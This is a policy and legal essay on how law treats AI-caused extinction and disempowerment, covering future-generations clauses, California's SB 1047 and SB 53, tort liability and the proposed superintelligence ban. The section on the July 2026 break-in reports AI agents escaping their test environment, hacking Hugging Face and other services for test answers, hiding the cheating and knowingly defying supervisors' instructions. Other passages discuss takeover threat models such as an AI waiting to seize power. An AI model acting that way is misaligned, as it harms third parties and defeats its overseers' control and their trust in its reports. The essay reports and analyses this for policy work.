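Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2021), found that 81 of 196 constitutions protect future generations in some way. Montana's constitution also binds private parties, since "the state and each person" must maintain a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". But when Montana's Supreme Court upheld a climate ruling under that constitution in 2024, the plaintiffs were sixteen young people who were already alive.

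It is less clear how much these clauses achieve. In *Do Constitutions Matter?* (2016), Chris Jeffords and Lanse Minkler found that countries with a related provision, a constitutional right to a good environment, had better environmental results. They used statistical methods to account for the possibility that greener countries are more likely to adopt such rights, though it is hard to rule that out completely. Even if these rights do improve air and water, that is only weak evidence that similar clauses would help prevent extinction.

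The best-known ruling of this kind comes from Germany, whose constitution has required the state since 1994 to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for the sake of future generations. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) concerned a climate act that required Germany to cut its emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 but left the targets for later years to government ordinances.

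The reasoning depends on a limit to how much carbon dioxide Germany can still emit if warming is to stay well below 2°C, because nobody yet knows how to remove the gas from the air on a large scale. If that limit were 10 units and the act allowed people to use 9 by 2030, everyone would have to make do with the last unit until the economy no longer needed any. Almost everything people do causes some emissions, and the constitution would oblige later governments to impose the cuts, so the act already had what the judges called an "advance effect" on freedom after 2030. They held that it violated fundamental rights because it didn't do enough to spread the burden over time, and they gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to fix it.

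The complainants, some of them children, won as living people who would bear those restrictions later in their own lives. The Court noted that they were not asserting the rights of the unborn, who have no fundamental rights yet. It did recognize that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but this duty is "solely objective", meaning that no unborn person holds a matching right. Environmental associations that wanted to sue as "advocates of nature" had no standing. Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not rely on the argument about future freedom, because German restrictions would never apply to them.

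An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, describes the result as a right against the effects that the state's inaction now has on people's freedom later. This argument offers little against Case E, the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems, even though young people today might live to see the handover's effects. The German judges could legally connect today's emissions to future restrictions because the constitution would force later governments to act, but no law will force later governments to depend on AI. The argument offers even less in Case F, where people remain free to do whatever they like.

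In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court allowed children to sue over logging on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. The children could sue for themselves anyway, so including the unborn made little difference to whether the case went ahead. *Children and Future Generations' Rights before the Courts* points out that even if future generations were clearly defined, harms to people in the far future would still be much less determinate than harms to children now alive.

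### International law

The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate for present and future generations. In its opinion of July 23, 2025, the Court described intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, as the idea that living people are "trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on.

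Intergenerational equity has a modest legal effect. It guides the interpretation of existing rules "without displacing or exceeding the limits of the applicable law". States must give due regard to the interests of future generations when they decide how to meet their climate obligations. The opinion doesn't give future generations a right of their own, and it concerns greenhouse gases, so it doesn't directly address AI.

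World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* in 2024. They defined future generations as those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", and pledged to safeguard their "needs and interests". The Declaration covers peace, health, technology and much else, but it is a political commitment that nobody can enforce in court. It is an annex to the *Pact for the Future* and includes a promise to invest in preparing for global shocks. The leaders only agreed to "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations. They will review progress during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

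Even a strong duty of this kind would probably extend only to the near future. The UN System Chief Executives Board (2024), which coordinates the UN's agencies, notes that people usually express duties to the future as duties to their children and grandchildren. On the assumptions behind the estimate of 100 trillion future lives, about 6 billion people will be born in the next 60 years, or 0.006 percent of the lives included in the argument from future lives.

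### People who will exist, or the existence of people

All of these texts appear to protect people who will exist, but not to ensure that future people come to exist. The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) are the clearest test of this because they make the strongest claims for future generations of any text here, though they are not binding law. Sandra Liebenberg, Ashfaq Khalfan and five colleagues drafted them, and a group of human rights experts adopted them. They forbid states to value future lives less than present ones. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something dangerous, and make that burden heavier as the threat becomes harder to remedy.

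Yet the drafters define future generations as those that do not exist now "but will exist". They add that nothing in the principles gives embryos or fetuses a right to be born or obliges anyone to give birth. They have good reason for this wording, because a right to be born could be used against women who don't want children.

The UN Declaration is similarly neutral. Its signatories promised to cooperate in responding to "rapid population growth, declining birth rates and ageing populations", without saying how many people there should be.

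If a woman leaves money in trust for her future grandchildren, the trustee has to look after it, but her children don't have to have children. Under the theory of a "planetary trust", which the United Nations University describes in its online archive, each generation holds the Earth in trust for its descendants, whose rights "have meaning only if we the living respect them". Generations that respect those rights will leave the planet in good condition for anyone born later.

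This limit matters less for violent extinction than for a gradual decline in births. If an engineered virus killed everyone in 2100, most of the dead would be people not yet born today, and the disaster would violate their right to life. The Maastricht Principles also call for strong precaution against irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life. The gap appears when the population shrinks without anyone dying early. Suppose AI companions became so appealing that each generation was half the size of the one before. After 33 generations, or about a thousand years, a population of 8 billion would have shrunk to about one person, and nobody would have violated a right.

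The claim has at least two exceptions. An article of UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) asks the living to strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", though the declaration is a moral appeal and is not legally binding.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 binds states and protects the existence of national, ethnic, racial and religious groups as such. Among other acts, it prohibits imposing measures intended to prevent births within a group. So law can protect a group's survival, including the births that would continue it. But the Convention applies only when someone intends to destroy the group, and the acts it prohibits are all done to living members or their children. It wouldn't apply to a population that dwindled by choice.

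### Whether law needs to value lost potential

Someone could reply that law doesn't need to value lost potential, because nobody can destroy humanity's future without first killing or coercing living people. An engineered pandemic that ended the species would kill eight billion people, and a permanent world dictatorship would deny everyone now alive a say in how they live. If law prevents those wrongs, it also protects the future, so nobody has to settle the argument about unborn people first.

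This is a strong reply for Cases B and D. The German judges reasoned similarly when they said that fundamental rights already require protection against environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". The reply also fits Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case, which doesn't depend on future generations. It has a practical advantage too, since voters who disagree about population ethics can agree that governments should prevent mass murder.

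The reply is weaker when a precaution would save few living people, and it can't account for Parfit's ranking of the partial and total wars. A legislature could accept these weaknesses and still do most of what writers on existential risk want.

The reply fails altogether in Case F, because there is no death or coercion to prevent. If the loss is as large as some theories imply, the law would be ignoring something nearly as bad as extinction. But a regulator who tried to prevent the loss would have to overrule contented voters for the sake of a future they don't want, based on a theory of value they reject. The reply fails only if people stay content. If some of the children grew up wanting to do the forbidden research and the police stopped them, the arrangement would coerce living people, who would have a complaint to bring to court.

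## Why statutes that impose duties leave extinction out

Disagreement about people not yet born may explain why no statute protects humanity's potential, but not why frontier-AI laws never mention extinction. Nearly everyone agrees that the death of all human beings would be a disaster, and a drafter could describe it in those six words. Nobody seems to have said on the record why California's drafters left extinction out, so every explanation is partly inference, though some have much better documentary support than others.

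### Legal form

The most obvious explanation is that companies must be able to foresee their duties and officials must be able to prove violations. Industry groups made this argument against SB 1047 in 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers might be liable for uses of their models that they could neither foresee nor block. It also complained that an early version exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they showed that a model had no hazardous capability, but required them to show this before training, when there was nothing to test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this requirement made little sense and removed the exemption in June 2024.

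The committee's staff were just as careful about single words. The bill told developers to "refrain from" releasing a dangerous model. Staff worried that this only required developers to try not to release one, so they checked a dictionary and replaced the verb with a prohibition. Other critics feared that officials would stretch the bill's catch-all category to cover misinformation. People who read the bill this closely had an obvious reason to prefer harm measured in deaths and dollars to a vague phrase like "humanity's long-term potential".

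Vagueness is a poor explanation for why these statutes leave out extinction, though it is a good one for why they leave out disempowerment and lost potential. "Extinction" is a definite term, and it is easier to apply than SB 53's "foreseeable and material".

A lawyer could argue, more convincingly, that the word "extinction" would be redundant for any listed cause, because the threshold of 50 deaths has no maximum. Courts try to read every phrase in a statute as adding something, so a judge who found extinction listed separately might wonder whether the ordinary threshold was meant to include it. No document shows that the drafters reasoned this way, but it would be normal drafting practice. Including the word could still have added something, by requiring companies to consider very unlikely disasters, which the word "material" may exclude.

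Proof is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Under SB 53, the Attorney General never has to show that a model endangered humanity. Only SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have required a court to judge the risk itself. Regulators in other fields do judge small risks. For example, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Its engineers can estimate this risk from the failure records of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for an AI takeover.

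SB 53's findings, where legislators give their reasons without imposing any duty, don't mention extinction. The findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns. Yet in 2018 California's legislators passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines that AI researchers and others had agreed on the year before. One of these principles, in the committee's paraphrase, is to recognize that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". A finding binds developers no more than a resolution does, so something other than legal form probably kept extinction out of SB 53's findings.

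### Nobody left to sue

After human extinction there would be no plaintiff, defendant or court. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, deters carelessness because companies expect to pay for the harm they cause, so it can't deter a harm that nobody survives. Bankruptcy creates a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Even if a court survived to seize everything the company owned, the company's expected liability would be only $50 million. At $14.2 million per life for 8 billion people, the expected harm is $11.36 trillion, more than 200,000 times as much.

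The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes that courts collect some of the difference in advance. An AI system might cause a harm small enough for its developer to pay for, through a failure that could have caused an uninsurable disaster. The court would then add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had run. Weil would also have courts treat advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, and he favors compulsory liability insurance. A simplified version of the calculation is:

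```
punitive damages = (chance of disaster × cost of disaster)
                   / chance of a smaller accident
```

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The disaster would cost $14.2 trillion, so its expected cost is $1.42 billion. Dividing that by the 1 in 10 chance of the smaller accident, the court would charge $14.2 billion after such an accident. A large developer could pay that and would have a strong reason to be careful. If the disaster would kill everyone, the charge would be $113.6 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy.

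Weil's method therefore extends tort law well beyond its usual limits, but not far enough to cover extinction. It also works only after a smaller accident. Carlsmith worried about a system that behaves well for years because seizing power isn't yet worth the risk, and such a system would leave courts with nothing to punish. Supreme Court precedent is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, though they may consider the harm the defendant could have done to the plaintiff.

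Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making developers buy cover for existential risks from the state before any accident, at a price based on experts' estimates of the danger. The state's promise to pay would be worthless after an extinction, so the cover would work as a tax on risk. It would give developers a reason to reduce the danger, but only if the estimates were reasonably good.

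A legislature can't leave extinction to lawsuits because no one would be left to obtain a remedy. That doesn't explain why a statute that operates beforehand would leave extinction out, since a duty to plan doesn't depend on survivors. SB 1047 had strong remedies that could apply before a catastrophe. Under the June 2024 version, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the deletion of a model that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor.

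The need to act early may still have influenced the drafting. Preventing extinction requires regulating things that happen well before it, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's escape from control. Similarly, a fire code sets rules for wiring and exits without mentioning the destruction of a city. The need to act early is the most charitable explanation of the omission. It fits loss of control especially well, since it's hard to see why drafters would list that as a cause unless they had a very large disaster in mind.

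### A state's reach

State legislatures mostly regulate conduct inside the state and harms to its residents, so extinction may look like a problem for national governments. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom disagreed with a version of this argument, that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

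The bills themselves are evidence against this explanation. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure by its importance to safety "in the state", but neither that bill nor SB 53 requires the dead to be Californians. Extinction would also kill all 39 million Californians. State laws can have large effects outside the state, too. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states.

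Congress doesn't face these limits, yet the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act left extinction out, even though Congress had in 2022 defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Jurisdiction therefore explains very little about the definitions. It has mattered much more in lawsuits to stop a supposed threat to the whole world.

### The end of the world in court

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. They alleged that it might create a strangelet, a danger people had also raised about the Brookhaven accelerator. They also feared a microscopic black hole that would swallow the earth, and a runaway reaction from a hypothetical particle called a magnetic monopole. Sancho and Wagner argued that because the United States had helped pay for the collider,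 federal agencies should have prepared an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a case about CERN's collider without deciding whether the fears about it were reasonable. The National Environmental Policy Act applies only to "major Federal actions", and the United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the collider, but quoted an earlier Supreme Court opinion that the political process was the place for such disputes.

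Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges ruled against him because he lacked standing, writing that "[s]peculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in fact". They added that the missing impact statement wouldn't have caused the earth's destruction, and that a ruling against the United States wouldn't have stopped CERN. The decision is not a binding precedent.

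According to Tan, an associate editor of the law journal MTTLR, government lawyers had argued that Sancho's injury wasn't personal to him, because the collider could harm him only by destroying the whole world. On that reasoning, no one could sue over a disaster that threatened everyone. But the Supreme Court had already allowed a state to sue over climate change in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), although nearly everyone shares the risk.

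When the law professor Eric Johnson studied the litigation over CERN's collider, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) recounts that a Swiss suit failed because CERN has legal immunity there, and that the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. Johnson expects courts to face more doomsday cases and includes "artificially intelligent machines" among the possible causes. According to Physics World, he thinks courts must halt such experiments under some conditions.

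Johnson explains why judges find this hard. When homeowners sue an airport over longer operating hours, everyone knows the planes will make noise, and the judge only has to decide whether the homeowners have a right to quiet. In a doomsday case, the judge has to predict a physical event, and the expert witnesses all have something at stake, whether a career in physics or their own survival. The published debate can also be hard to interpret. Two physicists who defended the collider answered only part of a critic's case. Johnson suggests they may not have wanted to make the critic look credible, but a judge would have had trouble telling whether that was the reason or they had no answer.

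An uneventful start at CERN's collider would not have shown that the critics were wrong, because in the disaster scenarios a black hole could grow slowly inside the earth for a long time. A CERN physicist nevertheless told colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to get the machine working. An uneventful launch would also fail to show that an AI system was safe, because the system could be waiting for a chance to seize power.

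Johnson describes how a legislature could remove most of these difficulties, which otherwise seem to support leaving extinction to other institutions. He thinks an injunction would have been "a slam dunk" if a public body had issued binding safety standards for accelerators and the collider had violated one. Sancho and Wagner had no such standard to rely on. The litigation is therefore a reason for legislatures to write rules, and California's Attorney General can enforce a rule without the kind of standing that Wagner lacked. A usable standard would probably limit something measurable, such as beam energy, and not simply forbid the destruction of the earth. That supports using proxies in the parts of a statute that create duties. There is no sign that California's legislators had the case in mind.

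### What people said about SB 1047

More documents support the political explanation than the others. The Assembly committee opened its June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Staff then repeated the warning to describe the danger the bill would help the state oversee. They also quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center's political arm was one of the bill's three sponsoring organizations.

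The bill measured harm in casualties and dollars, and so did its author, Senator Scott Wiener, when he spoke in public. In the same analysis, he wrote about medicine, wildfire forecasting, guardrails and the lessons of earlier technologies, but not extinction. He told KQED that the bill concerned harms "that people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. "It's not science fiction at all," he said. After the veto, his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* again described the bill in terms of cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime.

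Some supporters of the bill hinted at larger risks. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) quotes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who called the bill "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks. The quotation doesn't specify that scale, but Hinton and Bengio had both signed the statement on extinction.

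Opponents talked about existential risk more openly than Wiener did. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the critics. LeCun wrote on X that a few think tanks were pushing an illusion of existential risk. If Wiener kept extinction out of the bill to avoid this kind of attack, it didn't work, because the critics knew who the bill's sponsors were.

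Newsom didn't mention extinction in his veto message either. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and praised the laws he had just signed on "specific, known risks". According to Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024), he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, and the laws enacted that year dealt with problems such as election deepfakes and sexually explicit fake images. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says he vetoed SB 1047 under pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbyists. That account comes from a supporter of the bill, and the veto message mentions no such pressure, though it notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

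Li, who had opposed the bill, then helped lead the expert group that Newsom appointed. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The experts didn't decide whether the most extreme predictions about AI were right, but they said that inaction would be very harmful if they were. They also said that lawmakers need not wait for a disaster, since people know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. A statute could have mentioned extinction and still followed their advice.

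It is well documented that Wiener preferred to talk about weapons and cyberattacks, that opponents attacked SB 1047 for its connection with existential risk, and that Newsom wanted evidence. It is an inference that this experience kept extinction out of SB 53's text, but it seems the most likely explanation for why the findings don't mention extinction, since legal form gave no reason to leave it out there.

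### Experiments on how the public reacts

Politicians might avoid talking about extinction because it could distract people from harms that AI is already causing, or because it might not win support. Researchers have tested both ideas.

The argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms was prominent by 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants from a commercial survey panel, using samples balanced for ideology and gender. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

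The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

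| Effect of reading about existential risks | Result | Still significant after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (first study), +0.25 (third) | Yes, both |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (first study), +0.12 (third) | First study only |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | −0.42 (second study), +0.11 (third) | No, though the second study came close |
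| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | +0.36 (second study), +0.07 (third) | No |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. They fell clearly in only one comparison (−0.42, in the second study), and the larger third study didn't reproduce that drop. In every group, participants considered AI more capable of immediate harms than of existential ones. This is good evidence that reading a few headlines once doesn't distract individuals, but it is of little use for judging legislatures, which have limited time and staff, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

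The distraction claim is also a weak causal argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version into steps: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the worry about extinction too.

The other practical worry has more support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

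The result was inconvenient for Trippenbach and colleagues, who want stronger regulation and take the danger of extinction seriously. They suggest that people push away reminders of death and struggle to relate to an unprecedented disaster. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to SB 53's list of causes, did better than existential risk. But a forced ranking can't show whether the weakest message still persuades anyone. The survey also took place three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, so it can't have influenced the act's wording. At most, the survey suggests that a politician who instinctively avoided the subject had judged the public correctly.

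### Weak evidence or a hidden purpose

Skeptics say that statutes leave out extinction simply because the evidence for it is poor. A *Washington Post* article in 2023 called the danger "purely hypothetical". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence exaggerated, although it couldn't rule out catastrophic risks. The article also objects that warnings of extinction reflect the priorities of rich countries and overlook harms such as misinformation campaigns in Kenya. RAND's finding that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain also supports the skeptics' explanation. On this view, the drafters acted as careful legislators should by regulating dangers that they could describe in detail.

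In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* and *Post* articles, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. By that principle, a legislator would need to be confident that a danger's probability was tiny before leaving it out, and a lack of strong evidence for the danger doesn't justify that confidence.

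The skeptics' explanation also doesn't quite fit what the drafters did. SB 53 covers the possibility that a model could evade its developer's control and kill more than 50 people, although there was little evidence for it in 2025. The act applies only to "foreseeable and material" risks, so naming extinction wouldn't have forced any company to plan for it on weak evidence.

Critics could object that leaving extinction out conceals the law's purpose. This objection is strongest for SB 1047, because its committee analysis names extinction as a danger behind the bill, while citizens who read only the text would have thought it was about terrorism, computer crime and rogue machines. Concealing a law's purpose can also weaken it in court. But California judges often consult committee analyses to find the purpose of an ambiguous statute, so a judge deciding what "critical harm" covered could have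 found the warning about extinction there.

The warning about extinction was on the first page of a public document, so "concealment" is too strong a word. Legislators also vote for the same bill for different reasons. The state senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 before the committee's analysis, and it's unlikely that all 32 senators were thinking about extinction. Because the text was about weapons, cyberattacks and crime, people who disagreed about extinction could vote for it together, but a law written this way protects only against the harms they agreed on.

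### September 2026

The political explanation depends on the idea of extinction sounding eccentric, a premise that became harder to maintain in September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the founder of xAI agreed with him. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had hacked another technology company, so legislators also had a recent example of AI systems doing damage.

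On September 14, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A federal sponsor who once feared sounding foolish for mentioning extinction now has to consider that the president, who could veto the bill, has publicly rejected the idea. The FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican who needs votes from his own party, and he can describe his bill as a response to hacking without contradicting the president. Republican sponsors may now have a stronger political reason to leave extinction out.

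Democrats and independents have less to lose. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, had already quoted Hinton's warning in his data center bill. In early September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary describes systems capable of dominating humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", which is closer to disempowerment than to extinction.

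It is too early to tell whether the warnings will change what legislators write. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House had only one more week of work before its break for the midterm elections. The findings in the next bills will be a better test than the definitions, because a sponsor can mention extinction in findings without creating a duty or adding anything that has to be proved. A sponsor who still leaves the word out probably has a political reason.

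## Ways a statute could cover these outcomes

A legislature could cover extinction or permanent disempowerment in at least four ways. It could keep defining catastrophe by deaths and dollar losses, and rely on the resulting precautions to protect against larger disasters too. It could regulate what AI systems are able to do, whether or not they have hurt anyone. It could name the outcome in the statute, or define catastrophe by whether people could reverse the harm. The most ambitious American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a capability test with a named outcome.

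### Keeping deaths and dollars

The argument for the present approach is that the same safeguards stop both small and large disasters, as they largely do with engineered pathogens. The FRONTIER Act is probably the best American text of this kind, because it covers help with cyber weapons and would require its verifiers to weigh the magnitude of a risk as well as its probability.

The argument is weaker if extinction is more likely to have another cause. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 10 percent for AI and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. If safeguards on AI models halved the pandemic risk, they would remove 1.5 percentage points. SB 53 also addresses some of the AI risk, because it lists evading control as a cause, and a company that tests its models for deception reduces the danger of a takeover. But a company has no duty to look for a takeover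 that it expects to be peaceful.

A drafter could close some of the gaps without giving up the numbers. Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would let a court add up ten linked poisonings. A definition of "material" could deal with very unlikely disasters:

> A risk is material if its probability and the number of people it could kill, considered together, would lead a reasonable developer to take precautions.

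With that sentence in the act, a developer couldn't dismiss a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone merely because it is below some fixed percentage. The sentence wouldn't cover disempowerment, which may cause almost no deaths.

The computing threshold also needs attention because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more dangerous models over time, and raising it would exclude even more. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it.

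### The break-in at Hugging Face

The deaths-and-dollars approach would be more reassuring if smaller accidents gave regulators an early warning. An accident in July 2026 is a test of whether they do. While OpenAI was evaluating its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, more than a thousand of them escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

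Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in an August report that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents had also accessed four other services.

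The accounts of the break-in mention no deaths or injuries and no damage anywhere near $1 billion, so it was not a catastrophe under SB 53, New York's amended act or the FRONTIER Act. It is harder to say whether it revealed a catastrophic risk. Agents that hack a company without human supervision, and escape their developer's control to do it, match two of the listed causes, but they must also present a foreseeable and material risk of killing more than 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. A company could reasonably say that one break-in at a software firm doesn't show such a risk, while a regulator could reasonably ask what would have happened if the answers had been on a hospital's servers.

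SB 53 was already in force, but OpenAI may not have had to report the incident, because the act's rule on loss of control applies only when someone is hurt. The rule on deceptive models might have applied, since the agents hid what they were doing. The act exempts deception only in tests designed to provoke it, and this test measured hacking skill. The state would still have had to show an increased catastrophic risk, as defined by the act's thresholds. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

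The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, since it drops the injury condition, but not an early one. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents attacked between July 11 and 13, and the company found out on July 20 that they were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16. If the Act's 72 hours had started on July 20, OpenAI could have waited until July 23 to tell the government, a week after Hugging Face's announcement. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the delay at nearly two weeks, though it may be counting from when the agents first got out.

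A reporting duty gives no warning of something the developer hasn't noticed. If legislators want early warning, they would do better to require developers to monitor the agents they run internally and to set a maximum time for detecting an escape. They would also have to drop the injury condition, since an escape that hurts nobody is the least harmful warning they could get. The break-in did influence legislators, but through publicity. Sanders's office cites it as a reason for banning superintelligence.

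### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate) that would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. A system would qualify as superintelligence either by outperforming humans or by having the capabilities to take power from humanity or destroy it. Both definitions changed between the sponsors' September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and their September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprints as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

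| Test | Summary, September 3 | Release, September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Capabilities that exceed human ones across "most domains" |
| Power over humanity | Able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Able to "destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government |

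The September 3 comparison with humans would have covered AI that was only as good as people at many things, and any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. The later wording requires a system to be better than people at most things, which partly answers the objection that the bill would ban human-level AI. But it doesn't specify which people, and a model that beats the average adult at translation, programming and law exams may fall well short of the best translators, programmers and lawyers. There is also no agreed list of domains from which to calculate "most". A company would need to know both the comparison group and the list of domains to tell whether it was breaking the law.

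The test of power over humanity comes closer than anything else in these American texts to naming an existential catastrophe in a rule that binds developers. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill covers a system able to plan and carry out the "destruction or disempowerment" of humanity. The added word "destruction" brings in extinction, though it might also cover a collapse with survivors. Removing "undermining" narrows the test, since a disinformation campaign might undermine a government without threatening to replace it.

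This test fits Case D, in which an AI system or a small group takes power permanently, much better than SB 53 does. The bill's test depends only on what the system could do, whether or not it obeys its owner. Casar made the same point when he warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". The test also doesn't require disempowerment to be permanent, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to predict how long it would last.

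The prosecutor would have to prove the capability, and nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity. The bill therefore also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
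- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions;
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

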